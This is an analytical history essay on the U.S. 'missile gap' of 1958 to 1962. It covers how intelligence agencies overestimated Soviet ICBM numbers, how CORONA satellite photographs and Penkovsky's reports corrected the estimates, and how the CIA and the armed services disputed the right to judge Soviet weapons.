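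By August 1958 the Soviets had fired only four to six ICBMs over a long distance, according to the next NIE, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. These flights showed that the missile worked, but not how many the Soviets had ordered. A footnote explained that the drafters had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 100 and 500 to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and that the figures did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. But in the same paragraph the drafters wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizable force as early as practicable. A reader who combined the two statements would naturally have taken 500 as a forecast.

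Kaplan thinks the figure of 500 came from the bomber gap. The agencies had predicted 500 Bison bombers, and he writes that when that prediction failed, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. This is plausible, because analysts linked both figures to the same supposed Soviet plan to attack American targets. But 500 is also an obvious round number, and the drafters called it arbitrary.

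The tests then almost stopped for the second half of 1958. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, saw that this did not fit the forecast. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was reliable enough to deploy, so a country that had made six could not have 100 missiles ready in a year or so. Either the forecast was too high or the count of tests was too low, and Lanphier decided that the count was wrong. He told Senator Symington, his former boss, that people inside the CIA were misleading its Director, Allen Dulles.

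Dulles had an interagency committee look into the charge, which found no extra tests. The committee suggested that Lanphier's sources had included flights of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could observe. Symington still took the complaint to President Eisenhower at the end of August. Lanphier had an interest in the answer because a large Soviet force would help Convair sell missiles, but his reasoning about test flights was sound. Over the following months, Dulles's staff slowly accepted the other conclusion, that the forecast was wrong.

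### The Hyland panel and the pace of testing

In August 1959 Dulles assembled a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. Its members included the heads of several American missile programs, who knew how much testing a new weapon required. When they had last met, in November 1958, the Soviets had carried out 10 ICBM tests, and the panel expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. The Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the pace of the program was "deliberate".

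This was a sound inference from missing evidence. The Americans could detect almost every successful long-range flight, so a low count meant that few flights had taken place. A government rushing to deploy hundreds of missiles would also have had strong reasons to test them often.

But the panel still thought that the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. It changed its view of how fast they were moving but still assumed they would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, because they were still testing it and showed no sign of having a successor, though they were in fact developing two. The SS-6 was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon, because crews could not keep it fuelled for long and each launch site needed an enormous amount of equipment. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for better missiles. The panel took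 slow testing to mean a gradual build-up and did not consider that it could also mean almost no build-up of this model.

### The forecast of February 1960

The agencies used the panel's conclusion in NIE 11-8-59, which they approved on 9 February 1960. It was the first of these estimates to forecast the number of missiles on launchers, a better measure of what the Soviets could fire than the number in stock. Its conclusions, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, show how the drafters reasoned from American targets to a Soviet force.

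The estimators first calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force, and the missile sites that had no protection against blast. They estimated 400 to 500 on launchers in mid-1961. Only a crash program could produce so many by then, and they saw no sign of one. Even that force could not have stopped American bombers already in the air, or missile submarines at sea, from retaliating. They concluded that the Soviets would settle for fewer, but would still want enough to deter an attack, or to strike first if they expected one. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the forecast corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two.

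The target calculation was much less solid than it looked. Suppose that a share s of the missiles work, that a warhead destroys a base if it lands within a distance r, and that half of the working missiles land within a distance c of the target. The chance that one missile destroys the base is

p = s × (1 − 0.5^((r/c)²))

and the number of missiles needed for a 90 percent chance of destroying it is

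n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

In the 1958 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), analysts put the reliability of the first Soviet missiles at about 50 percent. They put the median miss distance at 5 nautical miles at first, perhaps 3 by 1962 and 2 some time later. If a missile destroys a base by landing within 3 nautical miles of it, and reliability stays the same, an attacker needs about 20 missiles for a 90 percent chance of destroying one base at the first level of accuracy, 8 at the second and 5 at the third. Attacking 50 bases would therefore take 1,000, 400 or 250 missiles. The 3-mile radius and the number of bases are invented for illustration. By August 1960 the intelligence agencies had decided that such results were "too various" to reveal Soviet goals, according to the NIE published by the Office of the Historian.

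The Air Force rejected the judgment about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. The table compares both forecasts with the number of launchers CIA analysts later worked out from evidence from the 1960s.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast, missiles on launchers | Air Force forecast |
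|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | Not given | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were far too high, although writers often blame the missile gap on the Air Force. For mid-1961, the agreed range was 35 to 50 times too high, and the Air Force figure fell inside it. For mid-1963, the agreed forecast was about four to five times too high, and the Air Force figure was the worst, at seven times the actual number.

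The Army and Navy chose about 140, the bottom of the 140-to-200 range. Both competed with the Air Force for money and had a strong incentive to play down Soviet missiles, so politicization can't explain why their estimate was also far too high. All the agencies had assumed that the Soviets would mass-produce the SS-6. The range showed only how much they disagreed given that assumption, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the full uncertainty.

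### The missing construction workers

In February 1960, after senators had criticized him harshly over the new forecast, Dulles ordered the agencies to look again at all the evidence on Soviet missile bases. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared. The committee in charge of the review had to demand the list formally, even though its chairman was an Air Force colonel.

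The reviewers examined about 95 places. They confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, and classed none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined. They considered the other 80 or so doubtful or ruled them out. One of the four possible sites was Plesetsk, in northern Russia, where the Soviets were deploying the SS-6, but the reviewers could not tell it from the wrong sites on their list.

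The Air Force argued that American collection had missed the bases. This was a serious argument, because the U-2s had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. The CIA later acknowledged that most of the estimators had also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment.

Proctor and Inlow tested this by asking American contractors what it took to build missile bases in the United States, then working out what the Soviets would need for 500 operational missiles. Inlow estimated that they would need numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, or about 1,000 for each missile. An aircraft might fail to photograph a launch pad, but a workforce of that size should have left many other traces across the country, and nobody had seen any.

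The argument was stronger than Vannevar Bush's search for new German power supplies, because the Soviets could hardly have built 500 launch sites without moving a great many people and materials. It did depend on mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would build as the Americans did, when they might have built more simply. That assumption was reasonable here because the SS-6 needed so much ground equipment. But the argument could rule out only a large force, since 20 missiles would have needed 20,000 workers at the same rate, and they might well have gone unnoticed.

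Some officers would not accept any argument of this kind. Kaplan describes SAC intelligence briefings in which Walsh and another general, George Keegan, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If an ordinary building may hold a missile, a photograph of ordinary buildings can't count against the forecast. American analysts had reasoned the same way about Germany, where they took silence as a sign of better secrecy.

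The review widened the disagreement among the agencies. By August 1960 the Army and Navy had lowered their forecast for mid-1963 to 200 launchers, from the agreed range of 350 to 450, while the Air Force had raised its own from 640 to 700. The services and agencies wrote 36 dissenting footnotes to that month's NIE.

More photographs might have settled the controversy sooner, but Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months while it was going on, because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. He allowed them again as pressure for an answer grew. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk. The flights then ended for good, and the question stayed open until satellites could provide the evidence.

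### From what the Soviets could do to what they would do

The public argument compared approved American programs with the 500 missiles analysts thought the Soviets could build if they tried. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Defense officials encouraged the comparison. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified in early 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. He also brought senators a statement in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called his $40.9 billion budget adequate, according to Time's *What About the Missile Gap?*.

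In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told members of the House that there was no missile gap. He explained that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", whereas the new estimate forecast what the Soviets would probably do. This was a better method, and the 1958 footnote had implied that readers should ask for it. It was also convenient for an administration defending its budget in an election year.

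Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, summoned Dulles to a joint committee hearing on 29 January and said he wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the new figures reflected new evidence as well as a new yardstick, and that this evidence gave analysts some idea of what the Soviets had decided to build. He reported that 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings had taken place in 1959, in a measured and orderly program. When Symington pressed him about tests that failed before launch, Dulles said his information on failures came from highly sensitive sources. The committee's lawyer cross-examined him until 5:35 p.m.

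The senators had some reason for suspicion. The forecast had fallen without any public explanation, as the bomber figures had, and Kaplan writes that nobody in Congress knew about the U-2. But the senators suspected that the new figures were too low, when they were still far too high.

### Leaks and the election of 1960

Officials who wanted larger forces or different policies leaked the more alarming judgments. According to Kaplan, Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force figures, so they assumed Eisenhower and Dulles were deluded or lying when they denied that there was a gap. Eisenhower was harder to alarm. He had asked his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that it had depended on false assumptions about Soviet factories.

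The leaks and the secrecy rules misled experts too. The RAND Corporation, a research institute sponsored by the Air Force, stopped receiving NIEs after 1958, when the forecasts were highest. From then on it got its figures from the Air Force. RAND's analysts tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but they did not know that other agencies had lower forecasts.

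In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," published in January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter argued that Strategic Air Command (SAC) bases were so vulnerable that the United States might be unable to retaliate after a surprise attack. He wrote that counting missiles on each side missed the point. That was true, but whether SAC was in immediate danger still depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. The article persuaded many people outside government who had little patience for cruder talk of a missile gap.

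Senator John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate, made the missile gap part of his 1960 presidential campaign. On television that October, he said that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association article points out that the intelligence agencies had given him estimates that they later lowered, so they were partly responsible for his error. It also cites a study that found he chose the Air Force figures over what administration officials told him. Kennedy won narrowly, but the candidates differed on many other issues, and nobody can show that the missile gap decided the result.

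The United States was ahead throughout. Its first Atlas became operational in September 1959, and the first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960.

### What the United States built, and who was to blame

After the Soviet test and Sputnik, the American government began or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once, according to Bird and Bird. The Air Force began to spread its bombers over more bases and to keep some in the air. It resisted building underground shelters for the bombers, arguing that the shelters might cost $10 billion and still not protect the planes from radiation. Kaplan suspects that the Air Force preferred measures that wore out bombers and so justified buying more.

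The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* calls the rush to build ICBMs a mistake and criticizes officials for sidelining the Army and Navy dissents. Following those dissents would have helped less than the article suggests. In February 1960 the two services were still forecasting 35 times the actual number of Soviet missiles for mid-1961, and they did not make a large cut until August, when the American programs were well under way. Some of what the United States built was also useful whatever the Soviets had. Polaris missile submarines, for example, were very hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they reduced the danger that Wohlstetter had described. The case against the rush is strongest for the extra missiles that were justified mainly by the supposed size of the Soviet force.

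In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the Board of National Estimates staff during the controversy, wrote a defense of the estimates for the Director's possible use with the next administration. He conceded that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. He wrote that the estimates had contributed to the crisis, "but they did not cause it". He blamed the impression made by Soviet missile and space successes, and the public comparison of Soviet capabilities with American plans. Intelligence officers had not made those comparisons as such, or published their estimates.

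Stoertz was right that Sputnik would have alarmed Americans without the CIA. But he separated the estimates too sharply from comparisons of Soviet and American forces. The drafters calculated how many missiles would cripple SAC and when the Soviets might have them, which amounts to such a comparison. And when McElroy spoke of a three-to-one Soviet lead, he relied on the intelligence agencies' figure for Soviet missiles.

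## How satellite photographs ended the missile gap, 1960–62

In August 1960, 110 days after the Soviets shot down the last U-2 to fly over their territory, an American satellite returned film that covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The official forecast at the time was well over a hundred Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25.

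### Film from orbit

The satellite belonged to CORONA, a secret program that the CIA and the Air Force had run together since 1958. The government publicly described the launches as a scientific series called Discoverer, and one of them carried four mice. The designers expected images sent by radio to be poor, so they decided to bring back the film itself. The satellite ejected a capsule of exposed film, a small rocket slowed the capsule so that it fell out of orbit, and a parachute opened at 60,000 feet. A transport plane near Hawaii snagged the parachute with a hook and winched the capsule aboard. Ejecting the capsule one second early or late moved its landing point by about five miles.

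Twelve launches between February 1959 and June 1960 brought back no film, as Ruffner recounts in *Proyecto Corona* (1995). Eight of the launches carried cameras. Four of these never reached orbit, the camera or film failed in three more, and the last capsule was lost when the rockets meant to steady it malfunctioned. The engineers never got a failed satellite back, so they inferred each fault from radio signals. They found, for example, that the film tore in a vacuum, so they switched to a polyester base.

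The Discoverer XIV satellite went up on 18 August 1960 with 20 pounds of film, and an Air Force crew caught its film capsule the next day. The photographs covered about 1.5 million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites, but no direct evidence of ICBM bases.

According to the CIA's *Corona*, the satellite program had attempted 17 flights with cameras by the start of August 1961, but only four had returned usable photographs. Those four covered nearly half of the area that interested American intelligence.

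### Why the first Soviet ICBM was easy to look for

The first CORONA camera had a ground resolution of about 40 feet, much worse than the U-2's. It could not show a truck, and a missile would have been a smudge at best. But the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, needed a base far larger than the missile.

The CIA's June 1961 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), describes what such a base required. The missile was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and could probably travel long distances only by rail. Each missile needed storage for at least five large tank cars of propellant, heavy equipment to lift it upright, and permanent buildings for assembly. The analysts thought the Soviets would build launchers in pairs several miles apart, and that a complex would take 18 to 24 months to complete. Photo interpreters could therefore follow the railways and look for new spurs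 leading to clearings and large buildings. They could compare these sites with U-2 photographs of the launch pads at the Tyuratam test range.

The Soviets built their bases in forests, which hid them from people on the ground but not from a camera overhead. Analysts still had to search an enormous area. For the longer-range version of the missile, they could not rule out anywhere on a railway between Moscow and Lake Baikal except the major cities.

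### The estimate of June 1961

When the agencies approved the June estimate, they had film from only two successful satellite missions and still could not positively identify a launch site outside the test range. They inferred a minimum of two to four sites from the direct evidence, but they put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers in 10 to 15 complexes. They based the larger estimate on judgments about how much their coverage had probably missed and how fast the program seemed to be moving.

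As in 1960, the agencies disagreed about whether the lack of evidence meant that the Soviets had few missiles or that coverage was poor. The Army and Navy took the first view and estimated "a few" launchers.

The Air Force blamed limited coverage and Soviet secrecy, and estimated at least 120. It conceded that some of its suspected sites might prove wrong, but added that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them".

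The State Department's intelligence chief thought 75 to 125 launchers most likely, but he wanted the estimate to include the largest possible force as well, which he put at 200. This worst-case figure was useful because he labeled it as such, saying plainly that 200 launchers were much less likely than 100.

### How much a failed search can prove

Bird and Bird write that the real task was to prove a negative, and that only full coverage of all potential launch sites would have been proof. Certainty would have required full coverage, but partial coverage can still show that a large hidden force is very unlikely.

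Suppose that clear photographs cover a share c of the area where missile sites could be, and that the rival has placed N sites independently of one another and of the coverage. The chance of seeing none of them is

P = (1 − c)^N

If the photographs cover half the area and there are 10 sites, the chance that they miss every site is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. With 2 sites, it is 25 percent. Finding no sites in half the area is therefore strong evidence against a force of ten sites but weak evidence against a force of two.

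These numbers are close to the real ones. By September 1961 the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, and 10 complexes was the low end of the June estimate. They had seen one complex that might be operational, at Plesetsk, but if there had been 10, the chance of seeing no more than one would still have been only about 1 percent.

The formula gives too much confidence if its assumptions fail. The simplest problem is cloud, which hides the ground, so c must count only the area the interpreters could see clearly. Some regions are cloudy for much of the year.

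Clustering matters more, because one gap in coverage can hide several sites. In its June dissent, the Air Force argued that the Soviets would probably put several complexes in each deployment area, and believed that 10 to 15 complexes lay in six areas. If each area had a 50 percent chance of being photographed, and was photographed either completely or not at all, the chance of missing all six would be 0.5^6, or 1.6 percent. That is 16 times the figure for ten independent sites. With only two areas, the chance would be 25 percent, however many sites they held. A government that knew which areas the satellites had not photographed could improve its chances of hiding sites by building there.

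Interpreters may also fail to recognize a site in a photograph because it is camouflaged or resembles something else, as a data center may resemble a warehouse in a commercial satellite image. A satellite photographed Plesetsk in December 1960, for example, but analysts did not firmly identify it as an SS-6 base until 1962. If interpreters recognize a share d of the photographed sites, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − cd)^N. With c at 0.5, d at 0.6 and ten sites, that chance is 2.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if they recognize every photographed site.

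There was good evidence, however, that the interpreters recognized most of the missile sites in the photographs. In the western Soviet Union they firmly identified about 50 sites, with about 200 launch pads, for medium-range missiles. These missiles were much smaller than the SS-6, and their equipment traveled on trucks. Interpreters who found so many of these smaller sites were unlikely to have missed many of the larger ones in the areas they had seen clearly.

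The photographs were better evidence about the existing force than about the force two years later. A site in its first weeks was just a patch of felled trees, and photographs taken in July couldn't show a site begun in August. But a complex took at least 18 months to build, so anything too new to recognize in mid-1961 would not be ready before late 1962.

### The estimate of September 1961

Two more satellite missions returned usable film in June and July 1961. In early September a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland, who had also led the 1959 review, concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies issued a new NIE, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The table compares it with the June estimate and the number of launchers CIA analysts later calculated.

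| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | 1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, agreed text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June, State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June, Army and Navy | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June, Air Force | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September, agreed text | 10–25 | No figure | 75–125 |
| September, Air Force | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
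| Actual | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The September estimate of the existing force was still too high. The drafters explained that the low end allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, which was close to the truth, and that the high end allowed for a few operational complexes they had not detected. That allowance was reasonable because only about half of the likely area had been covered. Their forecast for mid-1963 was the first in the controversy to be about right.

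The analysts now had five confirmed or possible missile complexes. They had suspected three of them, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, and many other places on their list of suspected sites turned out to be empty. The list, built from rumors and fragments of information, had been a poor guide to where the missiles were. Satellites could search whole regions without relying on it.

The Air Force dissented again, though it had cut its own estimate for 1961 by more than half, to 50 launchers. It argued that the Soviets must have deployed the SS-6 in substantial numbers because the missile had been available early and had performed well in tests. But the drafters assumed eight launchers per complex at new sites, and at that rate 50 launchers would require at least five operational complexes besides Plesetsk. If satellite photographs covered half the area, the chance that all five lay in the other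 half was about 3 percent. The Air Force could still have been right, but only if the photographs had missed the complexes by unlikely chance or the Soviets had sited them to avoid coverage.

### Penkovsky and the photographs

The other new source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, who contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers the following April. In a CIA report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe in a tremendous ICBM program when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

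The June estimate already cited, in a footnote, a clandestine report, almost certainly Penkovsky's, that senior Soviet officers dismissed claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk". It still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. Analysts made the large cut only after the summer's satellite film, which suggests that the photographs did more than Penkovsky's reporting to change the number.

It is harder to say whether he prompted the agencies to reconsider. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum of 8 May, records that they were already re-examining the evidence and might revise their figures. The memorandum came before the report of 16 May but after his first meetings, so the dates don't show whether he influenced them.

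Analysts had good reason not to rely on him alone. He was repeating what generals had told him, and a Soviet agent sent to make the Americans complacent would have told the same story. The thousands of pages of documents he supplied made it unlikely that he was such an agent, but the photographs provided a check that did not depend on his honesty.

His reports helped explain why the force was so small, which photographs could not show. Evidence from the test range at Tyuratam also helped. A new type of missile had exploded there in October 1960, killing many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and by the following spring two new ICBMs were flying. The low count then looked like the result of a decision to wait for better missiles rather than a gap in the coverage.

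### What the government told Khrushchev

Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported in *The Washington Post* that the maximum figure had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. The administration still had to decide whether to confirm this officially. Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and his threats were more effective if people believed his claims about missiles. According to Weapons and Warfare, refuting those claims might restrain him, but the news might also seem threatening.

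The Kennedy administration decided to let Khrushchev know that it knew the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech to businessmen in Virginia that did not mention satellites. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in that attack.

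### A thousand Minuteman missiles

Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government a new basis for its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, solid-fueled ICBMs that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, reached that number in stages and fixed it in late 1964, more than three years after the gap had disappeared.

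In his 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara explained the American buildup as insurance. The Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States could not be sure that they wouldn't. The September estimate gives this some support, because it said the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. But it also said that such a program would require major construction within the next year, which American intelligence expected to detect. Satellites had made it possible for the United States to build fewer missiles at first and add more if the Soviets began to build. The safety of that approach depended on how quickly American factories and builders could respond to a warning.

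A second, political explanation is that 1,000 Minuteman missiles may have been about the lowest number McNamara could defend to the many members of Congress who still wanted a large force. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Gresham, a writer on military history. Some White House advisers thought several hundred would be enough.

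McNamara's analysts also calculated how much damage each additional missile would do, and found that beyond a certain point more missiles added little. This was a good argument against building 10,000, but the returns diminished too gradually to explain the choice of 1,000. Politics explains that number better than the damage calculations or the wish for insurance, though the wish for insurance helps explain why a large program seemed reasonable. None of these explanations depends on the Soviets being ahead, which is why disproving the missile gap had little effect on the program.

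The Minuteman missiles that the United States built as insurance may have led the Soviet Union to build more missiles of its own. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasters in the 1960s underestimated the sacrifices that Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. But Penkovsky's warning suggests that Soviet leaders intended to build many missiles anyway.

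### Did exposure lead to Cuba?

Some historians argue that the exposure of his bluff pushed Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had very few ICBMs but 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory but not the United States. From Cuba, the same missiles could reach American cities, so moving some there was a much quicker way to threaten the United States than waiting for the new ICBMs.

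Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had, but Gilpatric's speech showed him that the Americans knew too. That would have mattered if he had been relying on the bluff in place of real missiles, and his conduct over Berlin suggests that he was. But he also had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed an invasion of the island in April 1961 and was placing its own medium-range missiles in Turkey. Exposure of the bluff probably made the Cuban plan more attractive, but the American lead and the threat to Cuba would have given him a motive even without the speech.

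## The armed services, the CIA and the right to judge Soviet weapons

American agencies argued about how many missiles the Soviets had and about which agency should make the estimate. The Air Force regarded Soviet bombers and missiles as its own subject, and for much of the 1950s the official rules supported it, but the CIA studied these weapons anyway. The dispute mattered because the services that judged the Soviet threat were also asking Congress for weapons to meet it.

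### The Office of Scientific Intelligence

After the war, Vannevar Bush headed the board that planned American military research, and he complained that the CIA had never begun to meet the board's needs. Weber (1972), in *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68*, thinks this may have been the strongest outside pressure for a separate CIA office for scientific intelligence. Two official reviews in 1948 also found scientific intelligence inadequate or badly coordinated. The Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) opened on 1 January 1949, combining the CIA's science branch with its atomic energy specialists.

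OSI's first head, Willard Machle, had degrees in science and physiology and had run an Army medical research laboratory. Many of his 100 posts were empty because scientists who had spent the war in uniform preferred industry or a university. He wanted OSI to cover any foreign scientific development that could threaten the United States, immediately or eventually. He also wanted a say in how the CIA collected information. In the summer of 1949 he traveled twice to Europe to see what sources were available, and returned arguing that his analysts could produce nothing without better information. He asked for much more power to choose and guide secret operations.

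The CIA's spies resisted. In February 1950 Hillenkoetter decided in their favor, and Machle resigned after fourteen months in the job. Machle's argument was sound in general, but it applied poorly to the failed atomic forecast, because in the Bitterfeld case the analysts had excellent information and rejected what it implied.

### How the services kept the weapons

National Security Council directives limited the CIA to economic and scientific intelligence and left military intelligence to the services, according to Bird and Bird. The agencies then had to decide where scientific intelligence ended and military intelligence began. The British drew the line at the prototype. Scientific intelligence covered a new missile until the first one was built, and military intelligence took over when production began. OSI tended to use the same rule. The Defense Department drew the line much earlier.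 It defined "scientific" as basic science and "technical" as applied science, and argued that all weapons belonged to the services because every weapon is an application of science. Under that definition, the CIA could study Soviet research on combustion but not a Soviet rocket engine.

Machle prevailed at first. His staff drafted a directive, approved in October 1949, that set up a Scientific Intelligence Committee with a CIA chairman and members from the three services, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee could decide for itself what counted as scientific intelligence.

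The services won the second in August 1952, when the heads of the agencies replaced that directive with another, DCID 3/4. They gave the services primary responsibility for weapons and the applied science behind them, and left OSI with basic science, medicine and the study of scientific resources. They also abolished the subcommittees on military subjects that OSI had spent three years negotiating. Weber calls this a "stunning reversal" and describes the Pentagon's definitions as a semantic trick. He was a senior OSI officer and briefly its acting head, so his history gives OSI's side of the quarrel.

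OSI did not obey the rules for long, if it ever did, and went on analyzing weapons under the heading "Applied Science". Its excuse was that the Director of Central Intelligence had to coordinate the services' estimates and needed a staff who could check them. The office later called this "keeping the Services honest". The CIA's economists also got around the rules, through their work on Soviet military spending.

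By early 1959 the agencies had rescinded the 1952 division of subjects. Weber attributes this to the fact that nobody could dispute OSI's right to do a job it did well. The CIA's control of the U-2 probably helped at least as much. Weber himself says that no other information affected OSI's work as immediately and widely as the aircraft's photographs.

### The joint committees and the new directorate

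The agencies had a joint committee on atomic energy from 1947, and it caused less friction than the others. Weber suggests this was because a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ran the American program, so the services had less of a claim to the subject. The committee had almost complete authority. For years it drafted the annual estimate of the Soviet atomic program and sent it to the heads of the agencies, bypassing Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates. Kent began to object in 1953, but his office did not take over the drafting until 1965.

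Missile intelligence was much harder to share. The services opposed a joint committee, probably because agreeing to one would have meant accepting that the CIA had a role in the subject. Allen Dulles complained to Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson that every Pentagon representative except the Air Force's was obstructing him. Wilson backed Dulles in January 1956, and the Guided Missiles Intelligence Committee began work that month. As part of the bargain, its chairman came from the Defense Department, so an Air Force colonel, Earl McFarland, presided over the missile-gap disputes. The CIA did not get the chair until 1962.

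The CIA created a directorate for research in February 1962, a few months before it won the chair. James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, had persuaded Director John McCone to set it up. Its first chief, Herbert Scoville, had run OSI since 1955. He received the CIA's U-2s but had to fight for almost everything else, and he resigned in June 1963. Albert Wheelon, a physicist who had served on the 1959 Hyland panel, took over that August on the understanding that OSI would move into the directorate. McCone renamed it the Directorate of Science and Technology. Analysts of Soviet weapons now worked under the same chief as the people who developed new ways to collect evidence about those weapons, an arrangement similar to what Machle had wanted in 1949.

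### Did the services see what suited their budgets?

Service parochialism is the tendency of an armed service to judge foreign threats in ways that favor its own weapons and budget. The bias can be sincere, since an officer who has spent his career with bombers may truly believe that bombers win wars.

The armed services' interests seem to have shaped their forecasts in the National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, NIE 11-8-60. The Air Force, which was building the American ICBMs, expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected about 50. The CIA's figure fell in between. Bird and Bird think the services' positions reflected their belief that the forecasts would affect their shares of the defense budget.

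Budget interests could explain why some forecasts were higher than others, but not why they were all so high. The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961, and even the Army and Navy's figure was more than twelve times that number.

Budget interests alone also don't easily explain the timing of the disagreement. In February 1960, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961 was only about a third higher than the Army and Navy's. Between February and August, the agencies searched their evidence on suspected launch sites and confirmed none outside the test range. The Army and Navy cut their forecasts and the Air Force did not, although the services wanted the same money as before. Budget interests may well have influenced how each service interpreted the failed search, but only because the evidence was ambiguous.

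Some officials whose organizations did not buy missiles also forecast more Soviet missiles than the CIA did. They included the intelligence chiefs of the State Department and of the Joint Staff, which worked for all the services.

Doctrine explains part of the pattern. The Air Force believed in winning wars by long-range attack, so its officers readily assumed that Soviet leaders wanted superiority in the same weapons. Training may have strengthened this assumption. George Keegan, one of the officers who claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in monasteries, had started out in an Air Force advisory group under Stefan Possony, a fiercely anti-Soviet professor. Kaplan writes that the group's job was to imagine horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then find the evidence. If so, the Air Force had told the group to work in a way Kent considered dishonest, starting with the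 conclusion and then looking for facts to support it.

Doctrine and budgets are hard to separate, because a service asks for money to carry out its doctrine. They seem to diverge in the Air Force's dismissal of Soviet mobile missiles, because crediting the Soviets with them would have made the threat look worse and helped the Air Force's budget.

Keith Brewer of naval intelligence had worked at the wartime atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, and for years he did not believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. The Navy estimated the Soviet supply of bomb material at about a fifth of other agencies' figures. The low estimate suited a service that competed with the Air Force for money, but Kaplan attributes it to Brewer's conviction that no other country could do what he and his colleagues had done.

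Unequal access to evidence explains less of the disagreement. Kent recalled no dispute in which one side had evidence that the other lacked, but the Air Force's list of suspected launch sites was an exception. In early 1960 the Air Force briefed the heads of the agencies on its view of Soviet deployment without giving the missile committee the data behind it. McFarland demanded a written version, which Parkinson and Potter compare to serving a summons on his own service. The committee's working groups then required every member to disclose what his agency held, and finished checking the sites in April. The disagreement had still grown by August, when it should have shrunk if unequal evidence had been the cause.

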